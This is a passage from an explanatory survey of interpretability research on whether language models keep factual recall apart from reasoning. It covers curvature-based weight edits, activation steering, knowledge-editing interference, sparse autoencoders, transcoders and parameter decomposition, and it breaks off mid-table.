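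Even the most specialized Qwen1.5 model is far from storing each topic in its own neurons. Its score of 0.184 means that deleting a topic's neurons reduced accuracy on that topic by only about 18 percentage points more than on unrelated topics. These reductions are measured as a share of the original accuracy and averaged over deletions of 10% to 50% of the neurons. Topics also seemed to interfere with each other, since deleting only 5% to 10% of the neurons sometimes improved models' accuracy on unrelated questions.

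### Sharing with facts and sharing with operations

The deletion results support the premise that facts share neurons. The athlete experiment suggests that facts with the same answer may share more neurons than facts about the same person. The baseball neuron helps the model identify the sport of many players, while nine facts about Michael Jordan depend on mostly different neurons.

Much less evidence supports the premise that the same neurons and weights also carry out general operations. The baseball neuron's response to "External Links" is some evidence for it, but a neuron can respond to a text without contributing anything useful to the output. None of these studies tested grammar or arithmetic after switching off the neurons behind a set of facts. A lookup could be spread over thousands of neurons in five layers, and those neurons could help look up many other facts without carrying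 out any general operations.

In the two-hop failures of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model, the neglected facts were available to the lower layers but not to the upper ones. This also suggests that memory and operations are not thoroughly mixed, because if they were, a late layer that has to combine two facts would probably have the second one nearby. This kind of separation by location is harmful, since a memory is most useful when any operation can use it.

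A model that avoids the problem by keeping two copies of a fact would be harder to edit. Suppose someone replaced Yoko Ono with another name in the early copy only. The model would give the new name when asked for John Lennon's spouse, but it could still answer "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

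## Whether recall and reasoning can be pulled apart by intervention

Researchers can test whether reasoning depends on the same parts of a model as factual recall by removing some of those parts and measuring how each ability changes. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, removed the directions in weight space that matter least, on average, to a language model's predictions. The model lost nearly all of its memorized passages, some of its facts and about a third of its mathematical ability, but almost none of its logical reasoning.

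### Sharp for one text, flat for many

A network's loss measures how badly it predicts. The curvature of the loss in a given direction in weight space measures how steeply the loss climbs as the weights move that way from their trained values. Earlier studies had found high curvature around memorised examples. If a model can predict a passage only because it has memorised it, a small change to the weights it uses for recall can make recall fail and sharply raise the loss on that passage.

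Merullo and colleagues point out that this reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts. Each memorised passage depends on its own directions, which hardly affect any other text. A direction that helps with grammar may have only moderate curvature, but it has that curvature for almost every text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage out of 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for all of them. The first averages 0.01 and the second averages 1, so the first is a hundred times flatter overall, even though it was a hundred times sharper for that one passage. They write that the sharp directions largely cancel in the average, but "diluted" would be more accurate, since their curvature measure is never negative.

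### Ranking the components of a weight matrix

An exact description of the curvature needs a number for every pair of weights. A matrix of 4,000 by 11,000 has 44 million weights, which make about 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs. Merullo and colleagues instead used K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 for training networks. It replaces the full description with two much smaller matrices, which here would have about 137 million entries in total.

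Let a be the vector of activations that enters a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss at its output, which measures how much the loss would change if the output changed. The approximation is

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = E[g gᵀ] and A = E[a aᵀ].

F is the Fisher information matrix, a standard substitute for the curvature. E is an average over tokens, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Merullo and colleagues estimated the two averages from about 20 million tokens. They calculated the gradients for next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so the method needs no labelled examples.

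Each eigenvector vⱼ of A is a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue μⱼ is the average of (vⱼ · a)². It is large if inputs often extend far along vⱼ. Each eigenvector uᵢ of G is a direction in the output, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is large if the loss is often sensitive to that direction. Together the two define a component uᵢvⱼᵀ, which reads from vⱼ and writes to uᵢ. The whole weight matrix is a sum of such components,

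W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ,

and the estimated curvature along each one is λᵢμⱼ. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* compares the method to principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which data vary most. This method looks for those that most influence the loss.

The edit ranks the components by λᵢμⱼ, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 60% of the total, and sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. Merullo and colleagues applied it to MLP layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32 in OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training text is public. In each of these layers, they edited the two matrices that lead into the neurons but not the matrix that leads out of them.

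K-FAC's ranking favours components used by many tokens, even more strongly than an exact calculation would. The exact value for a component is the average of the product (uᵢ · g)²(vⱼ · a)², while K-FAC multiplies the averages of the two squares. Suppose both squares equal 1 on the same one token in a thousand and zero elsewhere. The exact value is then 0.001, but the K-FAC estimate is 0.000001.

### What the edited model lost

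Merullo and colleagues searched the training text for passages the model had memorised, meaning it could continue them correctly for 48 tokens after seeing the first 64. The edit reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% on passages that had not been used to design it, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on famous historical quotations. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text in general, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

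Exact recitation is a strict measure because a single wrong token counts as a failure. If the model had an independent 93% chance of getting each token right, it would reproduce only about 3% of the passages. The edited model's continuations differed from the originals by about 70% of their length on average, but one early mistake can make the rest of a passage diverge. The drop to 3.4% therefore cannot be compared directly with scores on questions that need a short answer.

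When Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on those questions, its scores were 95% to 106% of the original model's on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on open-book questions, where the prompt includes a text with the answer. They were 74% to 86% on closed-book questions, which the model had to answer from its weights, and 66% to 74% on mathematics.

The table shows some of the individual scores, in percent. The last column gives the scores for Balanced Subnet, an earlier method by Sakarvadia and colleagues. It learns which individual MLP weights to switch off so that a model forgets a given set of passages but still predicts other text well.

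| Test | Original model | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation, training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Exact recitation, historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA), closed-book | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA), open-book | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
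| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Evaluating Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |

The trivia questions are the clearest comparison because the task is the same with and without a text. The edited model kept 95% of its score with a text and 83% without one. It could still understand a question and state the answer, so most of the loss without a text must have been in recall.

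Guessing keeps some of the logic scores from falling to zero, since a model that guesses whether a Boolean expression is true will be right half the time, but it can't explain why the score went up. Reasoning did not hold up equally well on every test. Logical deduction improved with three objects and got slightly worse with seven, and the score on a test of following directions fell from 70.8% to 62.4%.

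Among the ordinary tasks, the edit harmed arithmetic most, and the score for multi-step arithmetic fell to 40% of its original value. In one problem, only the final addition went wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote out the same steps in the same words. Both correctly calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260 and the edited model answered 220. Merullo and colleagues note that other pairs of answers were less alike.

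The edit also affected some kinds of facts much more than others. Accuracy on the largest city of a country or the lead singer of a band changed by at most a few points, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues interpret this as common facts surviving the edit better than rare ones. However, their ranking of the facts is only a rough measure of frequency, because it is based on how readily an earlier OLMo model, trained on different data, represents each type of fact in a simple linear form.

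### Narrowly used weights

These results fit better with a division between weights that many texts use and weights that few texts use than with a division between memory and reasoning. Logic and common facts depend on the widely used weights, while rare facts, memorised passages and much of arithmetic depend on the others. If the edit had removed memory and spared computation, arithmetic should have survived along with logic, and recall of the largest cities should have suffered as recall of chief executives did. One would also expect this division from the way the edit ranks components, since neither λᵢ nor μⱼ depends on whether a component stores or computes something.

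Arithmetic could be on the narrow side because the model has memorised many sums, so that 20 + 80 + 160 is partly fact lookup. Or the model may calculate sums with precise machinery that it uses for little else. Merullo and colleagues leave this open and cite work that supports each explanation. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they add numbers with a form of trigonometry. Testing whether the edit damages rare sums more than common ones might help distinguish the two explanations. Even if all arithmetic were memorised, the edit would not divide memory from computation, because it hardly affected recall of a country's largest city, which is clearly a stored fact.

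Balanced Subnet removed the training passages almost as thoroughly, yet multi-step arithmetic fell by only two points and closed-book trivia by less than two. Removing memorised passages therefore doesn't have to damage arithmetic or facts, even though all three depend on low-curvature components. But Balanced Subnet worked mainly on passages like those it was trained to remove, and the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. When prompted with a memorised passage, the model often repeated a word such as "measure" instead of continuing with ordinary text. It had presumably learned to block the passages but could still recognise them.

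The result may not depend on curvature. Merullo and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components and ranks them by size, without using any text or any information about the loss. On the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the smallest components worked about as well as the curvature edit, leaving 3.0% of passages and 17.5% of quotations intact at a perplexity of 22.5. The curvature edit had a clear advantage on quotations only on a 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 28% intact, compared with 40% for singular value decomposition. The team suggests that the two rankings may happen to agree, but did not test this directly.

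Merullo and colleagues list several other limitations. They don't claim to have erased the memories permanently, because memorised text tends to return after further training. Their estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable, and they call their explanation of why some tasks are more fragile speculative. The edit still needs some memorised passages, which the team used to choose which layers to edit.

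Recall and logic both passed through the same edited matrices, but the edit damaged them very differently. This counts against the premise, in the argument against a boundary, that what memory and computation share can't belong to one rather than the other. The separation is far from complete, though. The model kept at least 74% of its original performance on the closed-book tests, so most of what it knows either lies in the components that the edit kept or does not depend on these three layers.

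### A different way to find memorised passages

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight in the Pythia models had helped to reduce the loss on memorised passages during training. They then set the most influential weights to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing at most 0.002% of the weights stopped it from reciting any of the passages they studied, while the loss on similar passages it had not memorised changed by less than 0.1.

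This supports the claim that a model can lose verbatim memories without losing its general ability to predict text. It doesn't test the rest of the curvature study, because Eichin and colleagues did not measure arithmetic, facts or logic after the removal, and they describe the effects on other predictions as unclear. Merullo and colleagues also edited late MLP layers, whereas most of the weights Eichin and colleagues removed were in attention layers. Eichin and colleagues found memorisation throughout the model, but most strongly in the lower layers. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to interrupt a recitation. A recitation depends on many parts of a model, so disabling one part can interrupt it even if the passage is stored elsewhere.

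### A direction between recall and reasoning

Other researchers have looked for a difference between recall and reasoning in a model's activations. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, sorted questions into those that mainly need memory, such as the capital of a country, and those that mainly need reasoning, such as calculating (5 + 2) × 3. For questions from a broad academic test called MMLU-Pro, they had GPT-4o score how much reasoning each one required. They then took the residual stream at the last token of each question and calculated

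r = (average over reasoning questions) − (average over memory questions).

Questions whose vectors extended further along r tended to need more reasoning, according to GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in LLaMA 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which need both knowledge and reasoning, fell near the middle.

To test whether the direction r affects behaviour, Hong, Zhou and colleagues added a multiple of it to the residual stream in one layer while the model answered. Moving Gemma 2 9B toward the reasoning side raised its score on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, and moving it toward the memory side raised its score on the memory questions from 37.5% to 50.1%. Most other gains across the four models were smaller, often one or two points, and a few scores did not change.

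In one example, a push toward memory corrected an answer from LLaMA 3 8B. When asked how fast a sound with four times the frequency of another would travel through air, the model calculated that it would travel at a quarter of the speed. After the shift, it answered correctly that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency. The same treatment raised accuracy from 0% to 21% on a set of 184 questions that the model had answered wrongly and whose vectors were on the unexpected side. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions were chosen for their wrong answers and accuracy couldn't go down.

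Another test used school mathematics problems with changed names and numbers, which a model can't answer by remembering the original solution. Pushing the models toward memory reduced accuracy on these variants more than on the original problems, though a slight push improved accuracy on the originals. Hong, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the original problems in training and partly remembered the answers.

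The direction influences how a model approaches a question, but it is only one dimension of the residual stream and can't contain the facts themselves. Similarly, a person might answer one question from memory and work out another on paper, but that is little evidence of whether the brain stores knowledge and skill separately. The experimenters also had to know what type of question they were asking, because they chose the sign of the shift to match.

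The activation method groups school mathematics with reasoning, whereas the curvature edit impaired it along with factual recall. These findings are compatible, since a word problem requires both a plan and arithmetic, and in the sheep problem the edited model kept the plan but got one calculation wrong. The activation method classifies whole questions by how a model approaches them, while the curvature method classifies components by how widely the model uses them. The studies also seem to have asked the questions differently, since before any intervention OLMo-2 7B got 67.5% of the problems right in one study and 11.5% in the other.

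Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, came closer to the two-sided test needed to show that recall and reasoning happen in different parts of a network. They identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active in recall or in reasoning, then disabled each group. Disabling the recall group reduced recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling the reasoning group reduced reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling random groups of the same size reduced each by about 2%.

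This is the pattern expected from two partly separate systems, but the evidence is thin. There were only 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15 percentage points would be four or five questions. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the reported results come only from Qwen2.5 7B. Fartale and colleagues also describe early layers as specialised for recall and late layers for reasoning, but their list of consistently specialised layers includes layers 17, 19 and 25 under recall and layers 1 and 2 under reasoning.

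### Memorised mistakes

The dependence between memory and computation can also be one-way. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied this in small transformers that had to learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it. One model learned to add four-digit numbers, and another to answer two-hop questions about invented people. In each case, 5% of the training questions had wrong answers, which the model could reproduce only by memorising them.

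The addition model learned the rule first. After about 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct sum even for questions it had seen only with wrong answers. It began to memorise those wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still added new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues then found that the finished model still worked out the correct answer before replacing it with the memorised one. They converted the residual stream after each layer into a prediction of the first digit. After the third of four layers, this prediction matched the correct sum for about 50% of the corrupted questions and the memorised answer for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

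In the two-hop model, Du and colleagues tested whether memorised wrong answers depended on the intermediate step used in reasoning. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" by reasoning, a model must first identify Adam's mentor, a step it doesn't need if it has memorised an answer to the whole question. Projecting the mentor's identity out of the residual stream impaired the memorised answers too, though less than the correct ones. Almost all the connections the model used for reasoning were also among those it used for memorised answers, a set about twice as large.

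The addition model shows how the same neurons can support both recall and reasoning. One neuron responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. As the model memorised the wrong answer, the neuron's activation on that question fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to other sums kept the same broad pattern. When Du and colleagues gave the MLP neurons the activations they would have had before memorisation, the model lost most of its memorised answers but still added new numbers correctly.

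The curvature edit had a similar effect on an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier with random labels on 10% of the images. Before the edit, it gave 81.6% of these images their memorised label and 10.5% their true one. Afterwards, it gave 3.5% their memorised label and 66.5% their true one, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edit involved no further training, so the classifier must have kept most of what it needed to recognise the mislabelled images.

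These results support the premise that memory and general operations share neurons, and do so more directly than the study of athletes' sports. But they don't support the conclusion that the two are inseparable, because the memory can be removed without damaging the operation, though not the other way round. Memorised mistakes are also an unusual kind of memory, because each one overrides an answer that the model could work out. No rule predicts which sport an athlete plays, so a model recalling that fact has no correct calculation to build on. Du and colleagues caution that larger models, and models first trained on ordinary text, may behave differently.

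### How editing one fact disturbs others

The experiments so far removed memories in bulk. Someone who corrects a single fact needs to know what else will change, and overlap between facts should make a difference. Suppose a weight matrix W works as a simple memory that returns Wk for the key k. The smallest change that makes it return a new value v* is

W → W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k).

For another key of the same length, the edit changes the output by (v* − Wk) times the cosine between the two keys. The output stays the same when the keys are at right angles. If the cosine is 0.1, the output for the other fact shifts by a tenth of the change meant for the first.

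One such disturbance may do no harm, but they add up. If a hundred edits of equal size each disturb a fact by a tenth of that size, in unrelated directions, the total disturbance is about √100 × 0.1 = 1, as large as an edit aimed at the fact itself. If the disturbances all point the same way, the total is ten times as large.

*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) applies this kind of analysis to lifelong editing, the repeated correction of a model over time. Models can become unusable after dozens or hundreds of such edits. The paper extends the formula for a single edit to a series of edits and obtains an interference term, whose size depends on how much the representations of the facts overlap. If the representations were all at right angles to each other, the term would be zero and each edit would change only its target. The paper concludes that lossless editing is possible if and only if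 there is no superposition.

Superposition limits how many edits a memory can take and how large they can be, but it does not rule out useful edits. An edit made along a fact's own key also changes other facts whose keys overlap with it, and keys can overlap even without superposition. If there are no more keys than dimensions and no key is a linear combination of the others, an editor can avoid this interference by using a direction that overlaps only with the target fact's key. Dugan and colleagues' constructed MLPs allow exact changes for this reason. When there are too many keys for that, an edit can still work if the interference stays within each fact's margin.

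Overlap may not predict the damage in a trained model, because the formula describes the output of one layer and many other layers affect the answer. The comparison of editing methods by Garcia and colleagues is consistent with overlap predicting damage. AlphaEdit, which avoids the directions that other facts use, preserved far more of the unedited facts than ROME did. But the methods also differ in other ways, so overlap may not explain the whole result. A stronger test would measure the overlap between many pairs of facts before editing one fact in each pair, then check whether the other fact was damaged more in pairs with more overlap.

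In ordinary training, each batch of text updates the model's weights. Eichin and colleagues measured whether these updates pointed toward or away from the direction that would help the model recite a given passage. For memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training text, updates from other text increasingly pointed away as training went on, so the model needed repetition to retain them. For memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer, the updates were on average close to a right angle to that direction, and the model retained the passages without much repetition. This is expected if overlap causes forgetting. Forgetting was also weaker in larger models, which have more room to keep memories apart. However, these results come from simulated updates and 32 passages of each kind, and they concern verbatim text rather than facts.

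*CrispEdit* (2026), a later editing method, uses K-FAC curvature estimates to confine each edit to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, whether the edits are made together or one after another. Such an edit should have little effect on the model's average performance. But the results of Merullo and colleagues suggest a risk, because rare facts and much of arithmetic depend on directions that look flat on average. An edit could damage them without changing the average loss, unless the text used to measure the curvature contains enough rare facts and sums to make those directions look steep.

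## Sparse dictionaries of activations and of weights

Editing one fact disturbs others that overlap with it, so it would help to have a list of everything that shares the same weights. Researchers have three main ways of making such a list. A sparse autoencoder lists the properties that a network represents at one point in its computation. A transcoder rewrites an MLP layer as a large set of simple entries, each reading one direction and writing another. Parameter decomposition splits the trained weights into a sum of simple parts. None of these methods was designed to distinguish facts from operations.

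### What a sparse autoencoder lists

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h from one place in a network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

Training adjusts the matrices U and D and the offsets b and c to make

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

as small as possible on average. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and zᵢ is the amount of direction i in the reconstruction ĥ. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the coefficients and so drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of D have a fixed length, since otherwise training could escape the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions.

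Researchers call each coefficient a latent because it may not correspond to a feature of the network. There are far more latents than dimensions, so a dictionary can give each overlapping feature its own entry, and a perfect dictionary would undo the superposition at that point in the network. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers have trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 and one of 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. Researchers choose these sizes, so they don't show how many features a network has. According to the documentation of Gemma Scope, a public collection of over 400 autoencoders, many latents probably overlap, and finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

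The dictionary's training objective does not involve the network's weights. Suppose a latent for "plays basketball" is active at the last token of "Michael Jordan". It would look the same whether the MLP layers had looked up the sport or an attention head had copied it from an earlier sentence. To find out where the sport came from, experimenters would have to intervene on earlier layers. The dictionary also lists properties rather than facts. It may have one entry for Michael Jordan and another for playing basketball, but the fact is the connection between them, which is stored in the weights.

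The sparsity penalty can even make a dictionary show a connection that the network does not have. The penalty is lower when one latent represents a combination of two properties than when two separate latents are active. A latent for "lion" may therefore also represent "starts with L", so that the general latent for that letter does not activate on "lion". This is called absorption. Bussmann and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in Gemma 2 2B by training nested dictionaries that each had to reconstruct the activations on their own. The explained variance fell by two percentage points. Similarly, a latent for Michael Jordan could absorb "plays basketball". Removing the general basketball latent would then not remove the information that Jordan plays basketball.

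### Good scores without the right features

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so researchers usually judge a dictionary by indirect measures, such as how well a written description of a latent predicts when it is active. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that casts doubt on several of these measures. It compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well on several common measures, but they did worse at changing a model's behaviour on a particular task when a few latents were edited. This suggests that editing latents is a better test of a dictionary than describing them.

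Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents on them. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 directions matched a dictionary entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so explained variance is a poor measure of how many directions a dictionary has recovered. A third type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting.

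Real features differ widely in frequency. When some of the artificial features were much more common than others, the first two types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of which belonged to the most frequent features. The experiment left out correlations between features, so its percentages may not carry over to language models. If the bias toward frequent features does carry over, a dictionary would be least reliable for rare facts.

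A dictionary can also miss information that probes can read from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on records of chess games. Probes trained with labels scored 0.98 at recovering the tested properties of the board, whereas the best single latents scored 0.48. Dictionaries for a network with random weights scored 0.11, so the latents captured some of the model's information about the board, but far from all of it.

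The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is often important to the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which replacing the activations of a single GPT-4 layer with a 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstruction left the model predicting text only as well as it had after 10% of its training. Shi and colleagues describe another study, in which about 100 latents explained most of how Pythia 70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, but only if the reconstruction errors stayed in the calculation. When the errors were removed from the residual stream, the model's behaviour broke down. Someone using the dictionary to edit the model could not find a fact that lies in these errors.

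### Transcoders and memory entries

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input x. It computes

T(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(uᵢ · x + bᵢ) dᵢ + c,

and training minimises ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty. This is the formula that Geva and colleagues interpreted as a key-value memory, with uᵢ as a key and dᵢ as its value. Unlike the layers they studied, a transcoder keeps nearly all of its entries silent on any one input. A transcoder entry could therefore read "Michael Jordan" and write "plays basketball" without much help from other entries.

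The entries also make it easier to trace a computation from layer to layer. If entry i has activation zᵢ, its direct contribution to the input of entry j in a later layer is zᵢ (dᵢ · uⱼ). Since dᵢ · uⱼ is the same for every text, researchers can calculate it once from the transcoders' weights. The calculation leaves out attention, and it describes the original network only as well as the transcoders imitate it.

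However, a set of memory entries is not evidence that the original layer worked by memory. Suppose an MLP layer adds two digits by some general procedure. A transcoder with one entry for each of the 100 possible pairs could reproduce the layer's output perfectly, with only one entry active at a time. It would look like a table of 100 memorised sums. Shi and colleagues report that when Lindsey and colleagues (2025) analysed addition in a language model, the transcoder similarly had a separate latent for each sum. Lindsey and colleagues proposed replacing such latents with fewer linear transformations, each covering many inputs. A transcoder therefore can't show whether the model calculated or remembered the arithmetic that Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged.

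The number of entries also depends on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, an effect called feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on the same small language model. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine between their output directions was above 0.5. Of the latents in the smaller dictionary, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one, and the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. Counting entries would therefore give a different number of "memories" for each dictionary size.

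A transcoder may also learn to compensate for other transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model at once with transcoders trained to preserve its final predictions. When each transcoder received the original network's activations, as in training, the best set raised the loss by only 0.18. When each received activations already altered by the transcoders before it, transcoders trained the same way raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations failed when given the original ones. If every transcoder had imitated its own layer faithfully, the source of the activations would have made little difference.

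Pythia 2.8B used five layers to look up an athlete's sport, so separate transcoders, one for each layer, would spread that lookup over five dictionaries. A cross-layer transcoder has latents that read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. In an example from Shi and colleagues, such latents at the first layer of a seven-step chain replaced the chain. Replacing a chain this way shortens the description when a feature merely persists from layer to layer. But if the layers gradually refine a rough guess, as they seem to do for athletes, a one-step description would hide the refinement.

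### Connections that serve no purpose

Even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would be hard to interpret. A feature that writes direction d and a later one that reads direction u have a connection of strength d · u, which researchers call a virtual weight. The residual stream is narrow, so these directions overlap. For example, independently setting the strength of the connection from each of 4,096 tokens to each of 4,096 possible next tokens would require about 16.8 million numbers. If all the connections pass through a residual stream of 256 dimensions, two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers in total determine their strengths. Training can set the connections that matter most, but the same numbers also produce unneeded connections.

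In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) define an interference weight as a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They described its MLP layer with a transcoder, then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of actual parameters.

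The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the "E" is "IN", whose strongest output connection is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection can therefore only have made the model's predictions worse. It did little harm here because other parts of the model lowered the score of "utions". The attention layer, the MLP layer and the direct path from the current token all gave "E" a fairly high score, though none ranked it first. As in Chughtai and colleagues' study of fact recall, the correct answer came out on top because several contributions to its score added up.

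To separate useful connections from useless ones, Turner and colleagues used two measures. The effectiveness of a connection estimates how much it changes the model's predictions. For a connection of strength w to an output token, it is

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the source, p is the probability the model gives to that output token, and E is an average over text. If w and s are both 1, a connection to a token with p = 0.5 contributes 0.125 on that occasion, while one to a token with p = 0.0001 contributes 0.00005. A strong connection can thus have almost no effect if it favours something the rest of the model rules out. The effectiveness of the connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth of that of the most effective ones from "IN", and sorting by effectiveness moved the connection to "E" up to second place.

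The other measure, helpfulness, is the average increase in loss from removing the connection, so it is negative for a harmful connection. Helpfulness is closer to what we want to know, but most connections help on some tokens and hurt on others, so a reliable average requires a lot of text. The team calculated effectiveness for all the connections and helpfulness for samples of them, using up to a billion tokens.

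The most effective connections were nearly all helpful, and the best connection of each type was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one of that type. Moderately effective connections were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% helped on average, and keeping 90% of the sample's total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the connections. For the whole model, 2.4% is about eight million connections, nearly three times its number of parameters.

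A researcher who listed this model's memories by reading its strongest connections would record that "IN" is followed by "utions", an association the model never had a reason to learn. To tell real memories from false ones, the researcher has to examine text as well as weights. The researcher also can't simply delete the false ones, because a virtual weight is a product of the model's matrices, and changing it means changing parameters that many other connections use.

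Some of the harmful connections may come from incomplete training rather than a lack of capacity. Training used each of the 95,464 sequences once, and the loss was still falling at the end. Turner and colleagues also suspect that tokens and latents are the wrong units, and that the connections would be sparser between, say, languages or parts of speech.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq and Mendel's earlier construction, which packs many small networks into a large one, has weights that are a sum of one contribution per small network. Parameter decomposition attempts the reverse, recovering the contributions from the sum. Shi and colleagues trace the approach through two methods of 2025 that worked mainly on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at Goodfire, then developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a whole language model. They write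 each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where component c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c, and Δ is whatever the components leave out. There may be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition.

A good decomposition has to meet four requirements. One is that it must be faithful to the parameters, so the components and Δ must add up exactly to the original weights. The formula guarantees this, and a penalty keeps Δ small.

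It must also be minimal, so that each prediction needs as few components as possible. A second neural network estimates the importance g_c of every component at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the average over tokens of

Σ_c g_c^p,

where p is a positive number. Merullo and colleagues' curvature ranking gives each component one score for all text, whereas this estimate can call a component essential at one token and useless at the next.

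The third requirement is mechanistic faithfulness. If a component is unimportant at some token, then removing it, keeping it or keeping part of it should make no difference there, whatever happens to the other unimportant ones. Training multiplies each component by a number m_c between g_c and 1 and minimises

KL(f(x; W), f(x; W_m)),

which measures how far the predictions with the altered weights W_m depart from the original ones. It chooses some of the numbers m_c at random and others by searching for the combination that does most damage, which is the adversarial part. Simply removing all the unimportant components together would be a weaker test. Two components might cancel each other, so that the network works with both or neither but fails with only one. The stricter rule counts both as important.

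Finally, each component must be simple. One that reads a single direction and writes a single direction is already simple in one sense, but it may still serve two unrelated purposes. VPD therefore also penalises frequent use, with a term proportional to

Σ_c Σ_t g_{c,t}^p log₂(1 + Σ_s g_{c,s}^p),

where t and s run over the tokens in a batch of text. A component with importance 1 at 1,000 tokens costs 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 9,970. Two components that divide those tokens equally cost about 8,970, so training has a reason to split them.

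### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding matrix that represents tokens. The decomposition covers all 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers. It started with 38,912 components, and 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at each token.

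The table shows how well different selections of components reproduce the network's predictions. The last column gives the share of its training that the original network had completed when it reached the same loss. Only the first row includes Δ.

| Components kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
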